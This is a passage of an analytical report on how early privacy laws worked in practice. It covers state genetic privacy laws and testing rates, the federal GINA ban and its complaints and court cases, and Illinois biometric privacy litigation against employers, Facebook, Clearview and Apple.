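*T* is 1 if a person has taken a test and 0 if not. *C*, *D* and *R* are 1 if the person's state had a consent, anti-discrimination or redisclosure law at the time, and *H* is 1 if it had a general health privacy law limiting disclosure. The numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are estimates of how much each law changed the chance of taking a test. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as the number of cancer specialists, and the year effect accounts for national changes, such as cheaper tests. The controls include age, sex, race, insurance and family history of cancer.

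### What happened to testing

Redisclosure laws increased genetic testing, consent laws reduced it, and anti-discrimination laws had no detectable effect. MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing* reports that, in the published version of the study, control over data raised testing by 83 percent from the 0.54 percent baseline, and notice and consent rules lowered it by 69 percent.

The draft reverses the news article's two percentages. In the draft, consent laws lowered testing by 0.45 percentage points, or 83 percent of the average rate, and redisclosure laws raised it by 0.37 points, or about 69 percent. The estimates may have changed before publication, but such an exact swap looks more like an error in the news article. Both sources agree on the direction of each effect, and each effect amounts to roughly four people in every thousand.

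| Type of law | Share of survey respondents who lived under one | Change in people tested, in percentage points | Change in hospital systems offering tests, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 29% | −0.45 | −1.6 |
| Anti-discrimination | 89% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Redisclosure | 52% | +0.37 | No clear effect |
| General health privacy | 80% | +0.30 | +5.9 |

*Estimates from the 2015 draft.*

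The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. Given the draft's margins of error, the consent laws could have reduced testing by anywhere from about a third of the average rate to nearly all of it. The redisclosure laws could have raised testing by anywhere from about 10% to more than 100%.

The redisclosure result also appears only when the regression includes the other laws. When Miller and Tucker examined redisclosure laws alone, the effect was practically zero. They think this is because states with redisclosure laws often had consent laws too, which hid the benefit of the redisclosure laws. That is plausible, but it means the result depends on how well the regression can separate the effects of laws that often occurred together.

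By the draft's estimates, in a state with both types of law, one would have lowered testing by 0.45 points and the other would have raised it by 0.37, for a net fall of only 0.08 points. Montana's neural-data law combines the two approaches by requiring consent to collect brain recordings and separate consent to pass them on. If people responded to headsets as they did to genetic tests, the two rules' effects on the number of users might largely cancel out.

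Miller and Tucker's study doesn't show that calling genetic information property made any difference, because it grouped the five property states with those that only required consent for redisclosure. The property laws might have had a larger effect than the others, or no additional effect. In *Comprehensive Protection of Genetic Information*, Prince (2013) doubts that either a property model or a privacy model suits every situation.

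General health privacy laws increased genetic testing almost as much as the redisclosure laws for genetic data did. Miller and Tucker still see some support for special genetic laws, because these had effects beyond those of the general ones. But a state without a genetic law could apparently have reassured many patients by improving its general health privacy law.

### Laws against discrimination

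It is surprising that anti-discrimination laws had no effect, since they address the fear people mention most often. Perhaps patients hadn't heard of the laws or didn't expect anyone to enforce them. Some may already have paid for tests themselves to keep the results from insurers. The laws may also have made insurers less willing to cover tests whose results they couldn't use, which would have offset any increase in demand. The survey of genetic counselors that Everett cited had suggested the same.

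But the study's results are also consistent with a substantial effect. Nearly nine in ten respondents lived under an anti-discrimination law, which left few people to compare them with, and the draft's margin of error includes an increase of up to about two thirds of the average testing rate. Treating everyone in the 2010 survey as covered by GINA, the federal ban, didn't produce a clear effect either.

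More importantly, testing rates don't measure whether a law against discrimination prevents it. An employer might stop asking for genetic results while patients remain as nervous as before. The study therefore doesn't undermine Muñoz's proposal to regulate how companies use neural data, but it suggests that such rules may not make people more willing to use the technology.

### Was less testing a bad outcome?

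A fall in testing doesn't necessarily mean a consent law has failed, because the law is partly meant to let people refuse, and some patients may have declined the test after learning about the risks. Miller and Tucker generally treat more testing as desirable because someone who learns she has a dangerous mutation can take precautions. They cite research in which a double mastectomy reduced the incidence of breast cancer by 90 percent.

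The draft's breakdown by family history somewhat supports their view. Consent laws lowered testing by about one percentage point among people with a parent or sibling who had had one of the cancers these tests can predict, and by 0.27 points among everyone else. The laws seem to have reduced testing most among the people with most to gain from it, though the difference between the groups may be partly chance.

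Consent laws also had a much larger effect on people who seemed unusually concerned about privacy, such as those who had taken an HIV test without giving their full name. One explanation is that a consent form makes worried patients think of dangers they might not otherwise have considered. Tucker told MIT News that consent "with no parallel set of controls" made it harder for hospitals to persuade patients. A headset company may face less resistance, because customers rarely read what they accept when they tick a box during setup, whereas hospital patients usually discuss a genetic test with a counselor.

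### Checking for other explanations

Residents of states that passed consent laws might have been growing warier of medical tests in general. To check this, Miller and Tucker ran placebo tests on HIV tests and flu shots, which genetic privacy laws should not affect, so an apparent effect would suggest another cause. They found no clear effect of any genetic privacy law on either. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude small changes, but they rule out a general fall in medical testing as large as the fall in genetic tests.

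General health privacy laws were associated with more HIV testing. This makes sense because those laws protect sensitive health information, including HIV results.

Another worry is that states passed certain laws because of how their residents already felt about genetic testing. Miller and Tucker counted the genetic discrimination complaints from each state to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and found no clear connection with the state's laws. But the complaints were filed between 2010 and 2012, so they are only a rough guide to what people thought ten years earlier. Miller and Tucker also quote Sara Katsanis, a researcher at Duke University, who called the laws "very sparse and random". If states did pass them more or less at random, the laws are less likely to reflect residents' attitudes.

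With only three surveys, the authors could not check whether testing had followed similar trends in different states before the laws passed. Economists have since learned that such regressions can mislead when a law's effect grows or fades over time, because states that adopted the law early serve as a comparison for those that adopted it later. The comparisons in Chilton and Versteeg's book are less exposed to this problem, since their control countries left the right unchanged throughout.

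### Hospitals that stopped short of offering tests

Consent laws affected hospitals as well as patients' decisions. Using annual hospital surveys from 2003 to 2010, Miller and Tucker found that the laws reduced the share of hospital systems offering genetic testing by 1.6 percentage points, or about a tenth. This is some of the most direct statistical evidence that an early privacy law can constrain organizations, since it suggests that they withheld a service because of the law. But few legislators would have wanted this side effect.

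Hospitals may have wanted to avoid the cost of obtaining and recording consent, or they may have expected fewer patients to want the tests. Either way, losing a tenth of the supply would not by itself explain a fall in tests of two thirds or more, unless the hospitals that did not offer them would have done most of them. Many patients who could still get a test must have decided against it.

Redisclosure laws had no clear effect on supply. Miller and Tucker suggest that these laws made genetic data less valuable to hospitals, which could no longer pass it on freely, and that testing rose because patients felt reassured. If so, a limit on selling data can make a technology more popular but less profitable to supply. Delaware's strict limit on selling neural data could likewise attract customers to headsets while removing income that might have kept prices down.

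### What the comparison leaves out

The study does not examine how companies designed genetic tests, and a comparison of states would miss any change that a laboratory made nationwide. It also does not measure research. A redisclosure law could have encouraged more patients to take tests while making it harder for scientists to obtain the results, and the surveys would show only the first effect.

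The study's biggest omission is the home testing kit. Tucker told MIT News that the findings apply to hospitals with formal counseling, and that people who buy kits may feel differently about privacy. This gap was small at the time of the surveys. WEDI (2025), a health data organization, reported that by July 2025 about 21 percent of Americans had taken a mail-in DNA test, and that the bankruptcy of the testing company 23andMe had raised doubts about the security of data on 15 million people. The main federal health privacy law often doesn't cover such companies. Consumer headsets are much more like these kits than like a hospital test.

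States have since passed laws aimed at the kits themselves. Applied Clinical Trials' *Questions Arise Over Recently Passed Genetic Privacy Legislation* counts eleven states that did so within three years, often almost unanimously. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare kit sales and data practices across them, though the companies would have to share their sales figures. Researchers would also have to account for federal actions that applied in every state at once, such as the Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing its health tests directly to consumers. Even a good study of these laws would reveal little about legislating early, since the kits were already on sale nationwide when the laws passed.

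## Interviews, surveys and complaints: the US ban on genetic discrimination

Miller and Tucker found that anti-discrimination laws had no clear effect on testing, but that does not show what employers and insurers did with the results. Interviews, complaints and lawsuits offer some evidence, much of it about GINA, the federal ban of 2008. People have hardly ever used the act against the kind of discrimination that Congress most wanted to prevent. The ban may have deterred employers and insurers, or they may never have had much interest in genetic tests.

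### Thirteen years in Congress

The first version of the bill dates from 1995. Unlike Chile's amendment, it restricted businesses that were already well organized, namely health insurers and employers. In *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, Areheart and Roberts (2019) describe the final text as weakened by compromise with insurers and other businesses.

Makers of genetic tests were among the bill's strongest supporters. They had expected sales to rise as the tests improved, but surveys suggested that people were avoiding them partly because they feared losing their insurance or jobs. An industry may therefore welcome an early right that restricts others and brings in customers.

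Fear of genetic discrimination was much better documented than the discrimination itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015), a federal advisory committee learned that 68 percent of Americans worried about who would have access to their genetic information, and that 31 percent said it would keep them from taking a test. One opponent told a House subcommittee that the bill was "a remedy in search of a problem". Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, calls GINA the first preemptive antidiscrimination statute in American history.

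Congress hoped the act would prevent discrimination and reassure people enough to take genetic tests. It could achieve one aim without the other.

### What the act forbids and what it leaves out

Under GINA, a health insurer can't use genetic information to refuse coverage, set a premium or exclude a condition. An employer can't use it to decide whom to hire, fire or promote. Insurers and employers generally can't ask for the information either, though employers may collect it in a few situations, such as a voluntary wellness program. An employer can therefore break the law by asking, even if the worker refuses to answer.

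Under GINA, genetic information includes a person's test results, relatives' test results and diseases in the family, but not a disease that the person already has. An employer can't fire a woman because she has a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer, or because her sister has the disease. If she develops cancer herself, GINA doesn't cover the diagnosis, and she would have to rely on disability law.

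The act doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term-care insurance, or to employers with fewer than fifteen workers. In most states a life insurer could lawfully turn the woman down because of her mutation. Congress also declined to ban neutral rules that happen to exclude people with certain genes. It provided for a commission to reconsider that choice after six years, which was a sensible precaution in an early law, but Areheart and Roberts found that the commission had still not met.

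Parts of GINA repeated older law. Since 1996, federal law had prevented group health plans from using genetic information to refuse a member or charge that member more. But the plans could still ask for the information, and the rule didn't cover policies people bought individually. Disability law arguably already covered genetic discrimination at work, but Paul Miller, a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), told the Senate in 2002 that the law did not stop employers from requesting genetic information. The ban on such requests was therefore GINA's clearest addition to employment law.

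The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped health insurers from refusing people or raising their premiums because of their health, which made much of GINA's health-insurance section unnecessary. GINA's drafters could hardly have planned for this. Researchers therefore have only a short period in which to look for GINA's own effect on health insurers.

### Health insurers with and without a state law

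The most useful comparison predates GINA. In 2000 Mark Hall and Stephen Rich published a study in the American Journal of Human Genetics on state laws about health insurers' use of genetic information. They collected evidence in seven states, some with such a law and some without. They interviewed insurers in person and tested the market directly to see whether a healthy person with a serious genetic condition could get health insurance.

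Hall and Rich found almost no well-documented cases of insurers asking for or using the genetic test results of people without symptoms. This was true before and after the laws took effect, and in states with and without them. In their market test, a healthy person with a serious genetic condition had little or no difficulty getting insurance, and the state's law seemed to make little difference.

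They nevertheless thought the laws had made insurers less likely to use genetic information in the future. Insurers and agents knew about the laws only vaguely, but the laws had influenced what the industry considered legitimate. If that is right, an early law can establish a norm before anyone has a business that depends on breaking it. But this effect is much harder to verify than a refused application. Insurers have an obvious reason to tell researchers that they disapprove of discrimination, and genetic tests were expensive at the time, so insurers also had a financial reason not to use them.

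Patients were much more worried than this evidence justifies. Areheart and Roberts cite another survey by Hall and Rich, in which 67 percent of genetic counselors said that patients deciding whether to be tested for adult-onset conditions were highly concerned about discrimination.

### What people knew about the ban

A law can reassure only people who have heard of it. In *Public Awareness of Genetic Nondiscrimination Laws in Four States and Perceived Importance*, Parkman, Foland and colleagues (2015) report telephone surveys from 2010 in which the share of adults who had heard of genetic nondiscrimination laws ranged from 13.3 percent in Michigan to 19.1 percent in Oregon. Oregon had passed its own genetic privacy act fifteen years before the surveys, so time alone had not made the public familiar with the idea. Even among college graduates, awareness was below 26 percent in all four states.

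Other surveys from GINA's early years also found low awareness of the act. Areheart and Roberts report that only 26 of 295 people in one survey had heard of it, and ten understood what it covered. In another, with 1,699 respondents, 54.3 percent had never heard of it. Of 401 physicians, who might be expected to explain the law to patients, 54.5 percent knew nothing about it.

People who think they know the law often misunderstand it. In a *Correction* to their survey results, Lenartz, Scherer and colleagues (2021) reported that 16.2 percent of respondents rated their own knowledge of GINA as high. Of that group, 92.6 percent either didn't know that the act excludes life, disability and long-term-care insurance or thought it covered them. Someone who thinks the act covers life insurance might take a genetic test and only later discover that a life insurer can use the result.

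Lenartz and colleagues also asked how likely people were to decline a test because the results might affect their eligibility for health insurance. The average answer was 4.94 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 4.68 for employment. More than ten years after Congress banned both kinds of discrimination, many people still said they would avoid testing because of them. Larger surveys since then have also found poor awareness of the law.

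These results are strong evidence that GINA failed to reassure the public, but weaker evidence about whether it deterred discrimination. A large employer's lawyers who know the rule can remove a question from a medical form without the workers hearing about it. Public ignorance of the law mainly reduces complaints, because people rarely report a violation of a law they don't know exists.

Knowing more about GINA might not reduce people's worry much. Between two thirds and three quarters of the people in the four-state survey were concerned that life insurers might use genetic results, and GINA does not prevent this.

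### Complaints and court cases

A worker who wants to sue under GINA must first file a charge, or formal complaint, with the EEOC. The agency received 201 charges of genetic discrimination in 2010, and the number rose to 333 in both 2013 and 2014 before falling. In 2014 it also received 31,073 charges of race discrimination and 25,369 of disability discrimination (Insurance Journal, 2015). Genetic charges from 2010 to 2020 total roughly 3,000, about a tenth of the race charges in 2014 alone.

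| Fiscal year | Charges with a genetic claim | All charges | Genetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 333 | 88,778 | 0.38% |
| 2016 | 238 | 91,503 | 0.26% |
| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2018 | 220 | 76,418 | 0.29% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |

The figures from 2016 onward come from the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021), which does not explain the jump in 2020. The pandemic may have caused it. A disease in the family counts as genetic information, so a worker might have complained that an employer asked whether a relative had COVID-19. If so, the rise had little to do with genetic testing.

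A charge is only an allegation. Of the charges with a genetic claim that the EEOC closed between 2016 and 2020, a little under one in five ended in a settlement, another benefit for the worker or a finding that the complaint had merit. Some of those may have succeeded because of a different claim in the same charge, such as disability discrimination.

Areheart and Roberts collected 184 federal court decisions on GINA claims from November 2009, when the employment rules took effect, to June 2018. In about 60 percent of them, the worker alleged no facts that could support a genetic claim. Some plaintiffs seem to have assumed that the act covered anything biological, including race, allergies and their own illnesses.

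That left 48 separate cases with a plausible claim, and none of them alleged discrimination because of a genetic test result. In one case, an employer fired a woman the day after her genetic test, before it could have known the result. Only twelve cases had an outcome that favored the worker, and seven of those were procedural victories or remained unresolved.

The successful claims usually involved employers that had asked about family medical history, so Areheart and Roberts consider GINA more useful as a privacy law than as a ban on discrimination. Their reading is reasonable, though it is based on only a few successful claims. Some courts have also narrowed the law's protection. One judge dismissed the claim of a worker whose mother had AIDS because the worker had no genetic risk of getting it, although the statute covers family members' diseases and doesn't mention risk.

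Court decisions also give an incomplete view. All 48 cases concerned employment, because GINA doesn't expressly let people sue health insurers. Cases that settle early produce no judgment, and workers with clear proof of discrimination over a test result might be the most likely to get a settlement.

### The warehouse case

The best-known GINA case involved DNA tests meant to identify a culprit, not to detect disease. In 2012 someone began repeatedly defecating in a Georgia warehouse where a company called Atlas stored groceries. A manager compared work schedules with the times of the incidents to identify suspects, then had a laboratory take cheek swabs from two of them, Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds. The laboratory compared their DNA with DNA from the feces and found neither man was responsible.

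Both men filed charges with the EEOC, and they sued after it dismissed the charges within a month. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia had to decide whether the company had requested "genetic information". The laboratory had measured the lengths of stretches of DNA between genes, which can help identify a person but can't reveal a risk of disease. Atlas argued that Congress had meant to cover only tests for such risks.

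Judge Amy Totenberg disagreed. The act defines a genetic test as an analysis that "detects genotypes, mutations, or chromosomal changes", and the company's expert acknowledged that this analysis detected genotypes and mutations. She also pointed to an exception for laboratories that identify human remains and need their employees' DNA to check for contamination. If the act covered only tests for disease, those laboratories wouldn't have needed an exception.

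The jury awarded the two men $2.25 million in June 2015, according to the UNC School of Law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Test for 'devious defecator' was unlawful, judge rules* describes the ruling as groundbreaking.

Lawmakers probably did not foresee this kind of search, but they knew that the definition was broad. In 2007 a group of eleven legislators cited testimony from Francis Collins, who had led the Human Genome Project, that it would cover forensic identification and paternity tests. They urged Congress to narrow it, and the FBI proposed wording limited to disease. Congress kept the broad version. The case therefore shows how general wording can let an early right apply to an unexpected use, although Congress chose the breadth deliberately.

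The definition may still be too narrow for newer science. Areheart and Roberts note that it may not cover data about the microbes in a person's body or epigenetic markers, which are chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. If employers became interested in either, part of GINA would be out of date, though the rest would still apply.

The case also shows that complaint figures can miss violations. The EEOC had been unable to conclude that Atlas broke the law, so a count of the agency's findings alone would have listed one of GINA's clearest violations as an unsuccessful complaint.

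### Deterrence or little to deter

The lack of cases about test results has two possible explanations. GINA may have succeeded in deterring employers and insurers from using genetic tests, or they may have had little reason to use the tests in the first place. The second explanation currently has better support. Hall and Rich found that health insurers behaved much the same with and without a law, and Areheart and Roberts note that there were no reported cases under the 34 state laws that preceded GINA.

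The claim that GINA deterred employers would be more convincing if someone had documented employers using test results before 2009 and stopping afterward. The railway that tested its workers had stopped years before the law was passed.

Family medical history is different, because employers did ask for it and workers won some of the resulting cases. GINA evidently didn't deter every employer from asking, and it is not known how many stopped because of it.

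Hidden violations could also explain the low numbers. Few of the 48 cases involved a refusal to hire, perhaps because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason. An employer that found a genetic result online or in a medical file could reject the applicant without mentioning it. This possibility weakens the other two explanations, because discrimination could be common even though complaints are few.

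Life insurance offers one way to separate them, because GINA doesn't cover it. *Genetic discrimination and life insurance* (Joly, Ngueng Feze and Simard, 2013) reviewed more than twenty years of studies and found documented cases of discrimination. If life insurers regularly use test results where the law allows it and stop where a state forbids it, health insurers might have used them too without a ban. *Cardiovascular genetic counselor decision making about discussing life insurance with patients* reports that several states have passed or are considering bans for life insurers, so new comparisons are becoming possible. But a life insurer may gain more from predicting an early death than a health insurer does from predicting a disease that could appear after the customer has changed plans. Evidence from life insurance could therefore exaggerate what GINA prevented.

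Researchers could also compare employers just below and just above the fifteen-worker threshold in states without their own genetic discrimination laws. Connecticut would be a poor choice because its law applies to employers with as few as three workers. Very few small companies would order a genetic test, so questions about family illness would be a better measure.

Old medical questionnaires might be the most practical evidence. Many employers asked job applicants to fill them out, and the forms would show whether questions about parents' illnesses disappeared around November 2009. A sudden drop in such questions among employers that GINA covers, without a similar drop among exempt employers, would be good evidence that the act changed employers' behavior. Some employers evidently kept asking, since workers in Illinois have sued over these questions under that state's genetic privacy law.

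## Court records: biometric and genetic privacy laws in Illinois and Texas

Two early Illinois privacy laws, one from 1998 on genetic information and one from 2008 on biometrics, let people sue without first complaining to a federal agency, as workers must under GINA. People can claim statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation, without proving a financial loss. Both laws were almost unused for years before lawyers started filing class actions in large numbers. The court records describe companies' products and forms in much more detail than a count of complaints can.

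### A law prompted by a bankruptcy

The 2008 law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), followed the collapse of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. Investors put $340 million into it and millions of people signed up, according to Drinker Biddle (2019), but it closed in March 2008. It had collected data from customers of Jewel-Osco grocery stores around Chicago. Fingerprints, unlike payment cards, can't be replaced if stolen, and Stiehl and Dirk (2023) write that lawmakers were concerned about what would happen to the data after the bankruptcy.

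According to the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*, the group led the campaign for the act, and the legislature passed it unanimously. The original bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act*, named Pay By Touch, but the enacted findings, in Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2019), refer only to "finger-scan technologies".

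The Illinois rules cover fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, whatever device captures them. A company that holds such data must publish a schedule for destroying it. Before collecting any, it must explain in writing what it wants and why, and get written consent. A negligent violation costs $1,000 and an intentional or reckless one $5,000, or the affected person's actual loss if that is greater. State and local government agencies are exempt.

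The act stayed relevant because its wording was broad. Pay By Touch had already closed when the act took effect in October 2008, so a law limited to fingerprint payments would have had little left to regulate.

### What revived the act

Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, studied 909 BIPA suits in federal court from January 2015 to September 2024. They describe the act as largely dormant before 2015.

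By then face recognition had reached ordinary consumers. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned the photos people uploaded and proposed names for the faces, and in 2015 Illinois users sued over it. The act's private right of action let them sue without waiting for the attorney general. A user can't easily show how a stored scan of her face has harmed her, but the act provided statutory damages, and a class action combines many people's claims. A million claims of $1,000 are worth $1 billion, which made the case worthwhile for lawyers.

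It was unclear whether people could sue under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act if they had suffered no actual harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass. Six Flags argued that without such harm the boy was not "aggrieved", as the act requires. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation of his rights under the act was enough to sue.

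Fensom and colleagues count 12 federal suits in 2018 and 173 in 2020. The number of companies adopting biometrics also grew in those years, but hardly fourteenfold, so the ruling probably explains most of the increase.

Workers brought 58 percent of the federal suits. Of these, 83 percent involved fingerprints, typically because an employer used a scanner to clock workers in and out. Consumers mostly sued over face scans. The legislature's 2008 findings mentioned grocery stores and gas stations but not time clocks, so most of the litigation concerned a use that the law's drafters had not singled out.

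### Counting scans or people

The first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict was against BNSF, a railroad that scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its gates. In October 2022 the jury found one violation for each of 45,600 drivers. The award was $5,000 per violation, or $228 million. The judge later vacated the award, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

A few months after the verdict, the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023). Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant and had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a computer. White Castle argued that her claim arose with the first scan, so she had sued far too late. The court held that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission.

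That ruling let her suit proceed but also raised the possible damages, because the act sets a sum for "each violation". White Castle warned that 9,500 current and former employees might claim more than $17 billion.

If a smaller employer's 100 employees each scan a finger four times a day for 250 days, they make 100 × 4 × 250 = 100,000 scans.

| What counts as a violation | Violations | Damages at $1,000 (negligent) | Damages at $5,000 (intentional or reckless) |
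|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan | 100,000 | $100 million | $500 million |
| Every person | 100 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The employer has done the same thing in both rows, but the total in the first is a thousand times larger. People have five years to sue, according to the law firm Eimer Stahl, so five years of scans could bring the total to $500 million even for negligent violations.

Courts were unlikely to award such sums. The Illinois Supreme Court said in *Cothron* that damages appeared to be discretionary and that nothing in the act suggested it was meant to ruin businesses. Biometric Update's *Illinois heads off accrual precedent for biometric data privacy damages* reports that White Castle settled for $9.4 million. That is about $990 for each of 9,500 employees before lawyers' fees, close to the damages for one negligent violation per person. But a defendant deciding whether to risk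 a trial still had to take the larger figure seriously.

The court had also asked the legislature to clarify the damages. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act to treat repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method as a single violation, for which the person can recover at most once. Repeated disclosure to the same recipient is treated similarly. The employer in the example would owe at most $100,000 for negligent collection, though it might owe a second sum if it had also passed the scans to a payroll company. The amendment also allows electronic consent.

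Legislators didn't specify whether the new limit applied to suits already under way, and federal judges disagreed. Judge Elaine Bucklo ruled in November 2024 that it did, then reversed herself four months later. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* that the limit applies to pending suits, which settled the question for federal courts in Illinois. Illinois law applies changes in remedies to pending cases, but generally not changes in people's rights and duties. The judges reasoned that only the remedy had changed, because the legislature had amended the section on damages and left the consent rules alone.

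The plaintiffs objected that the number of times a company has injured someone is a matter of substance. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 per scan, his claim could have been worth $7.5 million, but after the ruling it is worth at most $5,000.

State courts may still disagree. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appellate court had yet addressed the question. It added that smaller claims may fall below the minimum amounts for federal jurisdiction, which would leave more of these cases to state courts.

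Lawyers had already become less eager to sue. Legal Newsline reports that the law firm Duane Morris counted 427 BIPA class actions in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a fall of about two thirds. The lawyers consulted for Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) thought the amendment was only one of several causes. Still, the consent requirement was essentially the same in 2018, 2020 and 2025. The number of suits depended much more on what a court might award than on what the act required of companies.

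### Products withheld from Illinois

A settlement shows that a company paid, but not that it changed its product. An employer can compensate its workers, hand out consent forms and keep using the same time clock. That would be compliance only on paper, although a law that mainly requires consent may require little more.

Some companies have kept products or features out of Illinois, and in some cases Texas too. Sony doesn't sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois. The dog has a camera that helps it recognize familiar people, and Sony has said the resulting data may be biometric information under Illinois law. In 2018 Google left out Illinois and Texas when it released a feature that matched people's selfies with faces in paintings. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, excluded both states in 2025 from a feature that recognizes regular visitors. ITIF, a technology think tank, complained in its statement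 *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024) that BIPA has led companies to limit what they offer in Illinois or leave altogether.

Aibo is probably the clearest case of BIPA constraining a company, because Sony withheld the robot dog from Illinois, named the law as its reason, and sold the same dog in other states. The act doesn't ban robot dogs or doorbells that recognize faces, but these devices also scan guests and passers-by, who have never opened an account and can't easily give the written consent it requires.

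These companies generally kept the design and gave up one state's customers. This helps researchers, who can see the difference at the state border, but it did nothing for people elsewhere. Whether it helped people in Illinois depends on how much they wanted the product.

Statistical work on BIPA has concentrated on lawsuits and payments. Fensom and colleagues, for example, measure who sued and over what, but not whether employers bought fewer fingerprint scanners. Comparing time-clock makers' sales in Illinois and neighboring Indiana before and after the *Rosenbach* ruling would better measure the act's effect on businesses.

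### Facebook and Clearview

In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of artificial intelligence, cited growing public concern about the technology and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He didn't present the decision as a response to the Illinois suit, which Facebook had settled for $650 million.

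The settlement, which a judge approved in February 2021, required Facebook to turn face recognition off by default for the Illinois users in the case and delete their existing templates unless they agreed to the feature. The worldwide shutdown is harder to attribute to BIPA. The Federal Trade Commission had restricted Facebook's use of face recognition in 2019, and in the fall of 2021 the company faced intense criticism over internal documents released by a former employee. If Illinois had been the only problem, Facebook could have switched the feature off just there, as other companies did.

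The suit probably still contributed, since it showed how expensive storing face templates could be. When the company, now called Meta, began testing face recognition against scam advertisements in 2024, it left out Illinois and Texas. But older, more general law had also had a similar effect in the European Union, where Facebook turned off Tag Suggestions in 2012 after the Irish data protection regulator reviewed its practices.

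The link to BIPA is stronger for Clearview AI, which copied billions of photos from the internet and built a search engine that identifies people by their faces. The ACLU sued the company under BIPA in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The second limit goes further than the act, which exempts government agencies.

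Clearview had said in 2020 that it would stop serving private companies, so the settlement partly confirmed an existing decision. But Clearview announced that decision while fighting another BIPA suit, so the act still deserves much of the credit. The settlement limited who Clearview could sell to more than it limited the technology. The company kept its database and could still sell to police in other states, and the Illinois ban expires in 2027.

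In a separate group of lawsuits, a federal court approved a settlement that gives class members the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview, about $51.75 million, according to Privacy World's *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025). Class members will receive more if Clearview prospers, even though the lawsuits challenged its business.

### Data that stays on the phone

Courts are now deciding whether a company can avoid BIPA by leaving face data on its customers' devices. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit refused to revive a case against Samsung because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data.

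Apple failed to end an Illinois suit over its Photos app, which finds the faces in a user's pictures, turns each into a "faceprint" of 128 numbers and groups the pictures by person. Apple argued that it neither collects nor possesses biometric data. On 30 September 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel ruled that Apple controls the faceprints it copies to its own servers because it can lock, move or delete them, even though end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading them. She left for trial the question of whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on the device (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

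If the distinction between servers and devices survives, companies will have a legal reason to keep face data off their servers, much as Farahany recommends for brain recordings. This would be one of the few cases in which an early privacy right favored a particular design. It would be harder to show that BIPA caused any company to choose that design, since Apple has long advertised privacy as a selling point.

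The trial may also test the act's wording. Apple disputes that its faceprints are scans of "face geometry", and the judge considered this a question of fact. If a jury agreed with Apple, the act's 2008 definition would not cover an important form of modern face recognition, and technology would have partly overtaken the act. Neither side disputes that, eighteen years after Illinois passed the act, Apple had no written retention policy for these data and had not obtained written consent from any Illinois user.

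Such cases can still be large after the 2024 amendment. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, put Apple's exposure at up to $32.5 billion, which would correspond to 6.5 million violations at $5,000 each. The judge has since removed one group of users, whose claim concerned only cropped photos. Other exemptions are also uncertain. A suit over a virtual tool for trying on glasses resumed in July 2026 so the court could consider whether the act's health care exemption applies, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

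### Do the suits reach the right targets?

Critics argue that BIPA enriches lawyers and punishes ordinary employers while doing little about surveillance. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, summarizes its own study in *Trial lawyers win, consumers & local businesses lose, law threatens helpful tech*, which attributes 88 percent of BIPA suits to disputes over workplace timekeeping. In eight consumer settlements, each law firm received an average of $11.5 million per case, while individuals received an average of $506.

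The comparison looks worse than it is because one law firm may represent more than a million people. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the settlement. The 88 percent figure is well above the share of federal suits that workers brought in Fensom and colleagues' data, perhaps because the two studies cover different courts and years.

A time clock may also be a reasonable target. Fensom and colleagues point out that consumers can usually decline a biometric feature, whereas workers may have few ways to opt out. A worker who refuses to scan a finger may risk losing the job. The legislature exempted state and local agencies, so private suits could not stop the police from using face recognition directly, but they could restrict a company that supplied it, as in the Clearview case.

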